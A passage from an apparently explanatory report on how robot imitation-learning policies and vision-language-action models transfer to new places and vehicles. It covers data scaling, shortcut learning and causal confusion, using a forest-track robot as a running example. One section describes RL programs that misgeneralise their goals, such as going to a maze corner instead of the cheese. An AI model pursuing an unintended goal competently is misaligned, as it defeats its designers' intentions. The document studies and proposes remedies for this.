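The cloned policy's fall from 22% to 16% is the difference between 11 and 8 successes, which could easily be chance. The policy was also already failing in its training environment, so the fall is not good evidence of poor transfer. He et al. attribute that failure to compounding errors and the lack of collisions in the planner's recordings. The practised network gives a better idea of the building's effect, because it had learned to deal with its own mistakes before its surroundings changed. It did best in a world it had never seen, so new places are not always harder. Its depth images record distance but not colour,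 which probably made the new worlds less unfamiliar to it than colour images would have.

The practice required a reward function that engineers wrote by hand and a simulator in which crashes cost nothing. The forest-track operator has neither.

### One change at a time

The cleanest measurements come from robots that handle objects on tables, where researchers can change one thing at a time. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested a two-armed robot by adding a soft toy as a distraction, laying a coloured cloth in the background, or asking the robot to handle an object missing from its training data. The researchers predicted the effects with a video generator, then recreated the scenes with real objects. Distractions harmed performance the least, new backgrounds harmed it more, and new objects harmed it the most.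 In many of the generated videos of failures, the robot went for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction. For example, it approached a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report raw counts for a humanoid robot that used only its arms, hands and neck in *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*. They trained one policy on recordings of the robot under remote control, and another on those recordings plus a much larger set of recordings of people doing similar tasks while wearing headsets that tracked their hands.

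| Task, and what changed | Robot data only: familiar | Robot data only: changed | With human data: familiar | With human data: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cup; background | 19 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 52 of 60 |
| Grasping from the side; object | 8 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 30 |
| Grasping from above; object's position | 7 of 20 | 15 of 70 | 13 of 20 | 29 of 70 |
| Pouring; position of robot and table | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
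| All tasks | 70% | 35% | 82% | 59% |

The robot-only policy lost half its success rate when conditions changed. Adding human recordings recovered a good part of that loss, although the recordings may already have contained some of the backgrounds and objects that were new to the robot. The pouring row is based on only ten attempts per cell, but it shows that moving the robot and the table, a change a person would hardly notice, can be enough to ruin a learned skill.

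A change in lighting can reduce a trained robot's success more than a change in background. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDemo*, trained a humanoid to tidy a table in one standard scene, where it succeeded in 90% of 50 attempts. Its success rate fell to 76% with a different background and to 46% under different lighting.

If these results carried over to the forest track, new trees beside it would be less of a worry than a new kind of barrier or a dark afternoon. This is only a rough guide. Recognising an unfamiliar barrier and stopping may be easier for a vehicle than grasping an unfamiliar object is for a robot arm, but outdoor light varies far more than laboratory light.

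### How many places does a robot need to see?

*π0.5* (2025) describes Physical Intelligence's VLA for two-armed wheeled robots. The model learned from about 400 hours of these robots doing housework in about 100 homes, and from recordings of other robots and images and text from the web. The company then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, on putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. Many of the jobs took two to five minutes, and the robots managed them consistently. The score was the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%.

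The researchers also trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They kept the number of distinct training examples the same, so that versions with more locations did not also get more data. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version performed about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

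That match depended on all the other data. When the researchers trained only on the mobile robots' recordings, both models did much worse, including the one that had practised in the test homes. Teaching a robot in the very place where it will work therefore did not suffice. In a separate test of picking up named objects, Physical Intelligence broke the effect down by source of data:

| Training data | Went for the right object, familiar category | Went for the right object, unfamiliar category |
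|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 86% | 80% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 66% | 33% |

Web data helped with unfamiliar kinds of object but made no difference for familiar ones. The full model scored higher on unfamiliar categories than on familiar ones, so the two sets of trials were probably not equally hard. Performance fell most after leaving out data from robots of another type that had worked in many other homes. Even the full model repeatedly failed on some things, such as unfamiliar kinds of drawer handle.

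An older study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), more carefully separates the effect of the number of places from that of the number of demonstrations. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutes recorded people doing simple tasks with a hand-held gripper and trained diffusion policies on the recordings. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran the policies over 15,000 times on a real robot arm.

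The main experiment used up to 32 places, each with its own object. Performance kept improving as places were added, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. When demonstrations were added in the same places, performance levelled off at about 50 per place, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 places. Policies trained with demonstrations from 32 places for four tasks (pouring water, positioning a computer mouse, folding towels and unplugging a charger) succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in eight new places.

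The forest-track operator has 40 demonstrations, all from one place. If the same pattern held for driving, another 40 in the clearing would help very little, and she would do better to take the robot to other barriers. But the threshold of 50 demonstrations comes from short tabletop tasks, and the researchers expect harder tasks to need more.

Even in this careful study, the ability to handle new situations came only partly from demonstrations. The image-processing network had already learned from a large collection of pictures. When the researchers started it from random weights instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

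### New instructions and new tasks

An operator should be able to change a VLA's task by changing its written instruction, without recording new drives. Physical Intelligence tested this in *π0.7* (2026), a report on a later model. The robots followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms they had never seen, and the model did significantly better than two earlier ones.

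Two other tasks were more revealing because they required the robots to do the reverse of what they had done in the training data. In that data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. A model trained on such one-sided data often repeats the behaviour it was trained on in that scene instead of following the instruction. The new model followed the reversed instructions more often than its predecessors did.

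This problem would be worse for a VLA fine-tuned on the forest track. All 40 drives come with the same sentence, so using the sentence doesn't help the network fit the fine-tuning data. If the operator later writes "stop before the clearing", she has little reason to expect the vehicle to stop there.

It is also hard to tell which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. In one of Physical Intelligence's showcase tasks, a robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer. It failed on its own but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. The company found only two episodes in its own data in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some in a public data set. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that an arm in the public recordings opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is close to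 the supposedly new task. Physical Intelligence considers those episodes quite different, and argues that the distinction hardly matters in practice because a recombined skill is as useful as a truly new one. That argument is fair for kitchens, where the training data contain a lot to recombine, but it is less reassuring for someone whose task resembles nothing in the data.

Another approach is to show the robot the new task just before it has to do it. Ma and colleagues' method turns a video of a person doing the task into a memory that the policy uses as it works, without retraining on that task. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 88.5% of attempts at five tasks it had been trained on, but only 11.5% of attempts at five new ones.

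Even that average overstates how well the method did on most of the new tasks. It implies 23 successes in 200 attempts, and 19 of those came from folding a box, which leaves 4 successes in 160 attempts at the other four tasks. A competing method trained on many paired videos of humans and robots reached 22%. π0.5, which got only a written instruction, reached 10%, so in this test the person's demonstration added almost nothing beyond what a written instruction could achieve. Operators can't yet count on teaching a robot a new task on the spot with a single demonstration.

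### Drones and ground vehicles outdoors

Results for vehicles are less detailed and considerably weaker than the best results from kitchens. *AutoFly* (2026) describes a drone VLA that learned from more than 13,000 recorded and simulated flights. In 200 real flights, some towards familiar targets and some towards unfamiliar ones, it succeeded 60% of the time indoors and 55% in an outdoor area with trees.

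The drone in *OpenFlyV2* (2026) learned from about 70,000 simulated flights and 60,000 examples of questions and instructions about images, with no real flight data. It then succeeded in 48% of attempts across four real environments. That is an achievement for a simulator-trained drone working outdoors, but the drone fails too often for unsupervised use. *WorldVLN* (2026) also moves a drone policy straight from simulation to reality. Its evidence is two representative flights, which show that such a transfer can work but not how often.

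These percentages aren't comparable, because the tasks and sites differ. They also reflect several changes at once. When a drone trained in a simulator fails in real woodland, the cause could be the layout, the look of real camera images or the way a real drone responds to commands, and a single success rate doesn't show which.

A ground robot did better with a less ambitious use of human driving. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how easily a vehicle can cross each piece of ground, rather than to steer. The network uses satellite images and other overhead data, and it learned from publicly available GPS tracks covering 1,130 kilometres of human driving. A route planner uses the resulting map, and conventional software drives the robot.

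On seven routes at two sites, a Clearpath Warthog, a large wheeled robot, drove paths whose lengths were within 5.5% of a human driver's. Operators intervened about 85% less often than when the robot used only its short-range planner. That planner covered only the robot's immediate surroundings, so the comparison combines the benefit of having any long-range map with the benefit of learning that map from people.

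This system avoids some of the changes that cause problems for a steering network, because the overhead view of a track does not depend on the robot's camera or on rain. But an old satellite picture can't show whether a barrier is closed now. The system could get the forest-track robot to the clearing, but the robot would still need to have learned to stop there.

### From one vehicle to another

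Suppose the operator moves her policy to a larger robot. Its camera sits higher, so the track looks different, and the old commands have different effects. A car-like robot with axles 0.5 metres apart turns in a circle of radius 1.4 metres when its wheels are turned 20 degrees to the left. With axles 1.5 metres apart, the same command gives a radius of 4.1 metres, so the robot may miss the bend.

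*DR-VLA* (2026), a study of four-legged robots that learn to walk outdoor routes from videos filmed by people, puts the two differences in a simple model. In slightly shortened form,

$$o_t = \Gamma_e(\zeta_t)$$

where $\zeta_t$ is the scene itself and $\Gamma_e$ is the way that body $e$ sees it. A walking person, a four-legged robot and a car can all pass the same hedge and get different images of it. They also move differently, so a person's steps don't specify a robot's commands. The proposed policy therefore has two parts. One predicts how the scene will change along the way and can learn from any body. The other converts this prediction into movement and needs recorded actions from the robot that will use it.

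Having the policy output waypoints instead of motor commands can make that second part smaller. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a policy for driving on pavements outputs positions a short distance ahead, measured from the robot. In simulation, the researchers put it on a four-legged robot and a humanoid by changing only the low-level controller that follows the waypoints, though they had to train a walking controller for each.

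On the forest track, a waypoint such as "half a metre ahead, ten centimetres left" describes the same position for both of the operator's robots. But if the heavier robot needs five metres to stop, waypoints won't keep it from braking too late, because the policy learned from drives in which braking began three metres before the stopping point.

An alternative is to train on many vehicles at once, but *CeDR-Nav* (2026) notes in its survey of such methods that performance may drop on robots unlike those in the training data, the same problem that arises in unfamiliar places. *CeDR-Nav* instead trains a separate policy for each robot from existing demonstrations.

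Robot arms again have the better results. According to The Decoder, π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced operators folding a shirt with these arms for the first time did about as well. The arms are longer and much heavier than most of those in the training data and have to approach the cloth differently, so π0.7 had to do more than replay stored movements. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) still uses 50 demonstrations on the new robot, after pre-training on data from other robots and from people. The forest-track operator has already recorded about that many, so at best, moving to a new vehicle would mean repeating all the teaching, with better results than the first time.

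### Would broader data be enough?

Many of these results suggest that if a robot fails in new places because it has seen too few, operators can improve transfer by training it in more. This assumes that errors fall as the number of training environments grows, that the places where the robot will work resemble those environments, and that operators can collect such varied data.

The evidence for falling errors is good, at least for robots that handle objects. Both the π0.5 experiments and *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found it, and the latter put a formula to it:

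$$1 - S = \beta M^{-\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the average score out of 1, $M$ is the number of places, each with its own object, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. For positioning a computer mouse, the score was about 0.93 with 32 places, and the researchers predict that 0.99 would take 1,191. These two figures give an $\alpha$ of about 0.53, which means that halving the gap between the score and 1 takes nearly four times as many places. A score of 0.999 would take roughly 100,000 places.

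The figure of 1,191 places is a rough extrapolation. The researchers fitted the line to six points, none beyond 32 places, and have not tested the prediction. They also left out any error that more data could never remove, because six points were too few to estimate it. If such error exists, the true curve flattens and never reaches 0.999, however many places are used. This hardly matters for a computer mouse, which is useful at 93%, but a vehicle that drives into one closed barrier in fourteen is not good enough to use.

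Whether a robot will be used in places like those it trained in depends on the job. Similarity is a reasonable assumption for kitchens, since nearly all have sinks, drawers and dishes. Even there, success at pouring water averaged 85% across the eight new places with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the robot must have done quite badly in some of them. An operator who works in one valley needs to know how well the system works there, and can't tell that from an average across many places.

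Garrett Warnell's reason for teaching unmanned vehicles on the spot was that they would end up in unfamiliar places. For many of these vehicles, that conflicts with the assumption that training data and the situations met in use come from the same distribution. A collapsed building, for example, differs from the buildings where data is easy to collect.

Counting the places where demonstrations were filmed can also overstate how varied the demonstrations are. Footage of a thousand forest clearings in summer contains no snow, and every clearing may have a red post beside the barrier.

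For vehicles, the weakest premise is that operators can collect the data. Four people gathered the demonstrations for towel folding and charger unplugging in one afternoon, because they carried a light gripper from room to room and needed no robot. Using the same method on forest tracks would mean 50 three-minute drives at each of 32 barriers, or 80 hours of driving, plus the time to haul the robot to each barrier.

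Training data for aircraft can be far more expensive to collect. Tucker (2026) reports on work at the University of Maryland to let unmanned jets refuel in mid-air, which requires them to find the funnel-shaped end of a tanker's hose. Donald Costello, a former naval aviator who works on the problem there, puts the cost of collecting data at $45,000 per flight hour and thinks training may take 50,000 images. A camera that stores ten images a second would collect that many in 83 minutes, for about $62,000. Yet Costello calls the necessary flight hours "almost 'unobtanium'", presumably because the images have to cover many kinds of light, cloud and weather, which would not all occur during one short flight.

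His team instead pasted images of a real funnel into refuelling videos and varied the weather by computer. This suits a program that only has to find an object in a picture. It would help a taught policy less, because an artificial image of a half-open barrier in the snow doesn't include the operator's decision about what to do there. Flying a small drone costs far less than flying a naval jet, but it would still mean waiting for the right weather.

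But operators may not have to collect such varied data themselves. Qiu and colleagues got much of their data from people wearing headsets, Viswanath and colleagues from public records of driving, and Physical Intelligence from a fleet of robots it had paid to operate. Probably the most promising version of the argument is that an operator could fine-tune a model trained on such data, adding only her own 40 drives.

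The tidying experiment of Ma and colleagues suggests that broad pre-training may not be enough for a policy to transfer well to new conditions. One of the policies they compared was a version of the pre-trained model π0.5 that also received the demonstration video. Like the others, it then trained on the task in a single standard scene. It succeeded in 68% of attempts in that scene, 42% with a new background and 32% under new lighting. The experiment covered one task on one robot, with 50 attempts per condition, but the training was close to what the forest-track operator would be doing. Even with a large pre-trained model, she would be wise to record some of her 40 drives on other tracks, at other barriers and in bad weather.

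## Why a system can learn a different rule from the one intended

The forest-track operator intended to teach "stop at a closed barrier", but her 40 drives fit "stop at a red post" and "stop in this clearing" equally well. They also fit "keep braking whenever the robot is already slowing" almost perfectly. A network can learn this last rule if it also receives the robot's speed or a few earlier images, as many driving networks do.

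The slowing rule can't explain why she starts to brake, but it gets almost everything else right. Braking evenly from one metre per second to a stop over three metres takes six seconds, or 60 recorded pairs, and the rule gets only the first pair wrong. Over the 40 drives, that makes 40 errors in 72,000 pairs, too few to stand out in an average.

### Why 40 more identical drives settle nothing

Let $b$ be 1 when a closed bar is in view and 0 otherwise, let $r$ be the same for a red post, and suppose the policy brakes with force $w_b b + w_r r$. The operator brakes with force 1 when both are in view and with force 0 when neither is. All her drives together therefore say only that

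$$w_b + w_r = 1$$

The weights (1, 0), which give the barrier rule, fit the drives exactly as well as (0, 1), which give the post rule, or (0.5, 0.5), which mix the two. Another 40 drives repeat the same equation, so they don't narrow the choice. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) prove the general version for linear policies. If a change to the weights cancels out on every recorded input, the changed policy fits the recordings as well as the true one, however many demonstrations the operator records.

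She needs a drive on which the rules would lead to different behaviour. In work on video games, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there leads to different behaviour from pursuing the right one. One drive can distinguish the rules for the forest track. She takes the robot to another track with a closed barrier but no red post. On the way she slows down for a rut and speeds up again, then stops at the barrier.

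| | At the old barrier | After the rut on the new track | At the new barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Stops | Speeds up again | Stops |
| Closed-barrier rule | Stops | Speeds up again | Stops |
| Red-post rule | Stops | Speeds up again | Drives on |
| Clearing rule | Stops | Speeds up again | Drives on |
| Slowing rule | Stops, once slowing | Brakes to a halt | Never starts to brake |

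Of the four, only the closed-barrier rule matches her driving throughout. In practice, she should record several such drives, because a single new stop adds 60 pairs to a collection of more than 70,000. A large network could fit that stop as an exception by memorising what that one track looked like.

### Shortcuts, causal confusion and wrong goals

Researchers use three overlapping terms for these failures. Shortcut learning is the broadest. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides what a robot observes into factors that are relevant to the right action and factors that aren't. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on the irrelevant factors. The forest-track robot has learned one if moving the red post changes what it does at the same closed barrier.

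Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies the operator's action for its cause. Some researchers use the term for almost any shortcut, such as when Dai and colleagues apply it to a robot arm that goes to the spot beside a bowl because the cup it should grasp always stood there. The term is more useful for the narrower case in which the misleading cue results from the action, as in the slowing rule. The robot's actions don't affect a red post, so the post rule works until the scenery changes. The slowing rule can fail even on the familiar track on a dry day, because the robot causes the slowing itself.

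Goal misgeneralisation describes the behaviour that results in a new situation, where the system is still skilful but pursues the wrong end. A robot that slides into a ditch in the snow has simply failed. One that follows an unfamiliar track perfectly and parks beside a red litter bin has misgeneralised its goal. The label depends on what somebody intended. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a game-playing program that learned to reach a yellow line. Once colour and shape come apart, its training doesn't determine which of them was the goal, so only the designer's intention can make the program's choice a mistake. (Inferring a reward function from the drives doesn't avoid this, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour.)

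### The brake light and the stopped car

Giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained to imitate the driver can predict braking accurately from the light. When the policy drives the car itself, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to predict braking from what is on the road, such as pedestrians.

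De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never performed well. In Pong, the policy that received the number predicted held-out actions better than the policy without it but scored worse in the game.

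Wang and colleagues compared driving policies in a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path had lower error on held-out data than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. An engineer who chose the policy with the lower held-out error would therefore have chosen the one that drove worse.

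*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the misleading input in the Atari games was added artificially. It argues that policies with access to earlier observations often have the same problem without such an input, because they can infer the previous action and repeat it.

The stopped car comes from simulated city traffic. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ten hours of driving by a program that knew the state of the traffic. The networks received a camera image and the car's speed. Suppose the demonstrating car waits at a red light for 30 seconds. At ten pairs a second, about 299 of the 300 pairs show a stopped car staying still, and one shows it pulling away. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is therefore right for almost all of these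 pairs, and the trained cars stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. The forest-track operator would create the same problem if she left the recording on while waiting for somebody to open the barrier.

They countered this by making the network also estimate the car's speed from the image. This pushes it to rely more on visible reasons for the speed, such as a traffic light or free space ahead, and less on the speedometer. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) selected the inputs that appeared to cause the driver's actions. It reported over 75% less inertia and over 30% fewer collisions in simulation. It measured both because crude fixes for inertia, such as making the car speed up, can cause crashes.

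Codevilla and colleagues also found that performance in unfamiliar surroundings sometimes fell as they added data, because the extra hours contained mostly ordinary driving. Results also varied considerably with the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Training twice on the same 40 drives might therefore produce two robots with different rules, although the researchers measured success rates rather than rules.

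### Programs that competently did the wrong thing

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation come from video games, where programs learned by trial and error from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a program was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the program went to the corner instead.

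In another game, the program had to collect keys to open chests, and only chests earned points. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the program kept collecting keys it didn't need before opening the remaining chests. This shows how a useful intermediate step can become a goal, as a fixed place can in the cheese and clearing examples.

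A little variation in training prevented one such failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Programs trained with the coin there ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the coin's position varied within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the program learned to collect coins anywhere.

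This is encouraging for the operator, but her robot has less to learn from than the game program did. The program could practise over and over and got no reward when it ran past a coin, whereas a cloned policy learns only from what she recorded.

### Reaching for the coke can

Large pre-trained policies also take shortcuts. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three of them to put a spoon on a towel. All three had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from many sources, and the pool included that task. The policies consistently picked up a coke can instead. The spoon and coke-can tasks came from different parts of the pool, each recorded in its own setting, and the policies appear to have chosen the task based on how the scene looked rather than on the instruction.

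Xing and colleagues produced the same failure on a real robot arm with π0, an earlier VLA in the π0.5 series. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave it the instruction for one task but put the camera in the other task's position, it did the other task.

To measure how closely a relevant factor $u$ (such as the object and its instruction) is tied to an irrelevant factor $v$ (such as the viewpoint), they use normalised mutual information:

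$$\overline{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

$H$ is the number of bits needed to specify a factor's value, which is $\log_2 k$ for $k$ equally likely values. $I$ is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose the training data consist of two equally large sets that share no objects and no viewpoints, and that each set contains $k$ objects and $k$ viewpoints, freely combined. The viewpoint then reveals which set an image comes from, which is 1 bit, and nothing more about the object. Specifying the object takes 1 bit for the set and $\log_2 k$ bits for the object within it, and the same goes for the viewpoint. So

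$$\overline{I} = \frac{2\cdot 1}{2\,(1+\log_2 k)} = \frac{1}{1+\log_2 k}$$

The measure is 1 with one object and one viewpoint per set, 0.5 with two of each, and 0.25 with eight of each. These are special cases of their general formula, $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the sum of the four bit counts within the sets.

The numbers fall only because the total variation, the bottom of the fraction, grows. The top stays at one bit, because the camera position still identifies the set with certainty, even with eight viewpoints per set. Variety of this sort makes the shortcut harder to find, but the shortcut still fits all the demonstrations. If the forest-track operator recorded eight kinds of barrier, each with a different kind of red post, "stop at anything red" would still fit every drive.

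Overlap between the sets of demonstrations makes the unintended rule wrong. Xing and colleagues prove that their upper limit on the measure of correlation falls as the sets share more values, and reaches zero when they share all of them in equal proportions. In the experiment with π0, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. If half the demonstrations in each set showed this object, the measure would drop from 1 to 0.4.

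| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The shortcut degree is a human assessor's score for how far the robot did the wrong task because of the viewpoint. The shared object was unrelated to the two original tasks, but it removed the shortcut between them. The real-robot test was small, with one arm and two cameras, but simulations with three kinds of policy gave similar results. In those simulations, the policies stopped using the shortcut before they could do the right task. Their success rate stayed at zero for a while after the rule had changed, so a success rate alone can hide progress as well as problems.

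Adding variety can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues went from 2 viewpoints to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one VLA's success under swapped conditions fell to zero. The operator would make the same mistake if she recorded one barrier in the rain, another in snow and a third at dusk, because each condition would identify a barrier and give the system a new shortcut.

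It is less certain why a system would rely on the look of the scene rather than the instruction. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple patterns first, and that the parts of the training pool differ much more in their images than in their wording. If they are right, the forest-track robot is more likely to learn a rule based on a large patch of red than one based on a thin bar that its camera can barely detect from three metres.

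### Breaking the ties in the data

The most dependable remedy is to vary the cues independently. The barrier can be open or closed, the post present or absent, and the robot in the clearing or elsewhere. That makes eight combinations, so 40 drives allow five of each. This takes no more driving than the original plan, though somebody has to move the post and take the robot to a second site. With more suspected cues, the combinations soon outnumber the drives. The operator can then toss a coin for each cue before each drive, which keeps the cues roughly independent without covering every combination.

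A computer can supply some of the variation. When Xing and colleagues had a program swap objects between images, π0's shortcut degree fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated versions of robot recordings with new backgrounds and lighting. They report that success in unfamiliar conditions improved by over 54%. They also found that too many artificial recordings can make training unstable, so they choose the proportion carefully. New backgrounds would help against the clearing rule, but not against the post rule unless somebody thought to have the program erase the post.

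### Letting the operator mark what matters

The operator usually knows why she stopped, so she could tell the robot. CIVIL, a method from Dai and colleagues, lets people do this while they demonstrate a task to a robot arm. They stick small printed markers on the objects that matter and name those objects aloud ("pick up the cup"). A program then blacks out everything else in the recorded images, and the policy learns from what remains. Nobody will place markers or give hints once the robot is in use, so a second network learns to extract the same information from the full images.

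Ten people tried the method by teaching a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and spoken hints. Dai and colleagues then trained policies on seven minutes' worth of each kind. The policy trained with hints brought the cup to the machine in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain behavioural cloning, even though it was trained on fewer demonstrations. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, and each of the three training runs was tested on only nine arrangements.

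The other objects on the table were placed randomly in that study, so it tested resistance to clutter more than resistance to a consistent false cue. A separate experiment with an expert teacher was more like the red post case. During training, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the arm had to press, but in the tests it could stand elsewhere. CIVIL again did better than the comparison methods, including one that also learned from images with the relevant objects picked out.

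Two things could still go wrong at the barrier. The program keeps a rectangle around each object the operator names, and a post right beside the bar may fall inside it. The second network also learns from full images in which the bar and post appear together, so it could use the post to detect the bar. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk with extra images of new arrangements, in which people mark the relevant objects without giving demonstrations. For the forest-track operator, that would mean photographing other barriers, which is much less work than driving to them 40 times.

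*InSpire* (2025) requires less work from the teacher. The vision-language-action model (VLA) must state the direction of the named object before choosing an action. On a real arm, this raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on familiar tasks and 26 on new ones, but the same model gained only 1 and 3 points in simulation. To prepare the correct answers for real recordings, the program uses the place where the gripper closed as the object's position. The nearest equivalent for a vehicle is the place where it stopped, which is next to both the bar and the post and so doesn't show which one the teacher meant.

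### Removing misleading demonstrations

Sometimes the data already contain examples that contradict the shortcut, but too few. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the demonstrations responsible for failures and removes them. After the robot makes some test runs, the program estimates how much each demonstration made the robot's actions in those runs more likely. This counts in the demonstration's favour if the run succeeded and against it if the run failed. The engineers then drop the lowest-ranked demonstrations and train again.

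In one test, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but most of the horizontal pulls happened in front of a white background. In front of white, the trained arm often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. After the method removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background from the demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts, up from 11.

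This method wouldn't help with the 40 forest drives. Deleting some demonstrations could restore the balance when the white background only usually went with horizontal pulls, but the red post goes with the closed barrier in all 40 drives, so any selection from them has the same defect. The method also uses test runs, and if all of those take place in the clearing, there are no failures to trace. It becomes useful once the operator has recorded a few drives at other barriers and the original 40 outweigh them.

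### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, change what the policy learns to represent. Their method, DILL, uses a program to alter the viewpoint, background, camera properties or image quality of about 158,000 robot recordings. One network learns to give the same output for two altered versions of the same clip, so it keeps what happens and drops how it looks. A second network learns to keep the appearance and drop the events, and an extra training term keeps the two outputs separate. The VLA then learns to predict the first network's output for the next few moments and bases its actions partly on that prediction.

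Kim and colleagues tested this in simulation with a setup like Xing and colleagues'. Each group of tasks had its own range of viewpoints in training, and the test swapped these ranges between groups.

| Policy | Success with swapped viewpoints | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts the future, with task and appearance mixed | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts only the task part of the future | 0.44 | 0.06 |
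| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

A policy that has to predict outcomes may still learn the wrong rule. In the second row, for example, the viewpoint also helps predict what the next images will look like. On a real arm, DILL raised success under swapped conditions from 29.7% to 80.2% and eliminated the shortcut, which the plain VLA had taken in 47.2% of cases. But a version that represented only the present, without any prediction, reached 83.3% and also took no shortcuts. The improvement therefore came from separating the task from its appearance. Prediction seemed to add about five percentage points when shadows, clutter or other disturbances appeared, but that gain was within the margin of error.

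The engineers' choice of alterations affects what DILL treats as appearance. If a post stands beside the barrier in every altered version of a clip, DILL will probably treat it as part of the task, so someone still has to suspect that the post could mislead the system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover shortcuts based on things like object layout or a demonstrator's habits, and that a background irrelevant in one task may matter in another.

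### Do corrections repair the rule?

Corrections work well against the slowing rule because the rule shows when the robot drives itself. The robot slows in a rut and stops in the middle of the track, and the operator drives it on. The data now include moments when the robot is slow and the right action is to accelerate. Codevilla and colleagues name two ways to tell true causes from false ones. One is to give demonstrations in situations the policy itself has reached, as the operator does here, and the other is to model the causes explicitly.

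Two other methods can resolve this confusion with less of the operator's time. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act as many policies, each using a different subset of the inputs (16 policies for four inputs), and asked the expert only about situations in which these policies disagreed most. In their tests, this resolved the confusion with far fewer questions than DAgger. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, ask the expert no further questions. They vary the system's starting state and use the results to identify misleading inputs. They have so far tested this on two simple simulated machines. For the forest-track robot, this might mean starting some drives from a standstill halfway along the track.

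None of this reveals the post rule on the old track, because the operator has nothing to correct there. Questions about situations where the candidate policies disagree don't help either, because the program can only ask about places the robot has reached, and the bar and the post stand together in all of them.

Corrections on other tracks can change the rule, but they may repair only part of it. If we consider only the bar and the post, the robot can meet four scenes: both, neither, the bar alone, or the post alone. A rule assigns "stop" or "go" to each scene, so there are 16 possible rules. The 40 drives determine the action for the scenes with both and with neither, which leaves four rules: stop at a bar, stop at a post, stop at either, and stop only where both are present.

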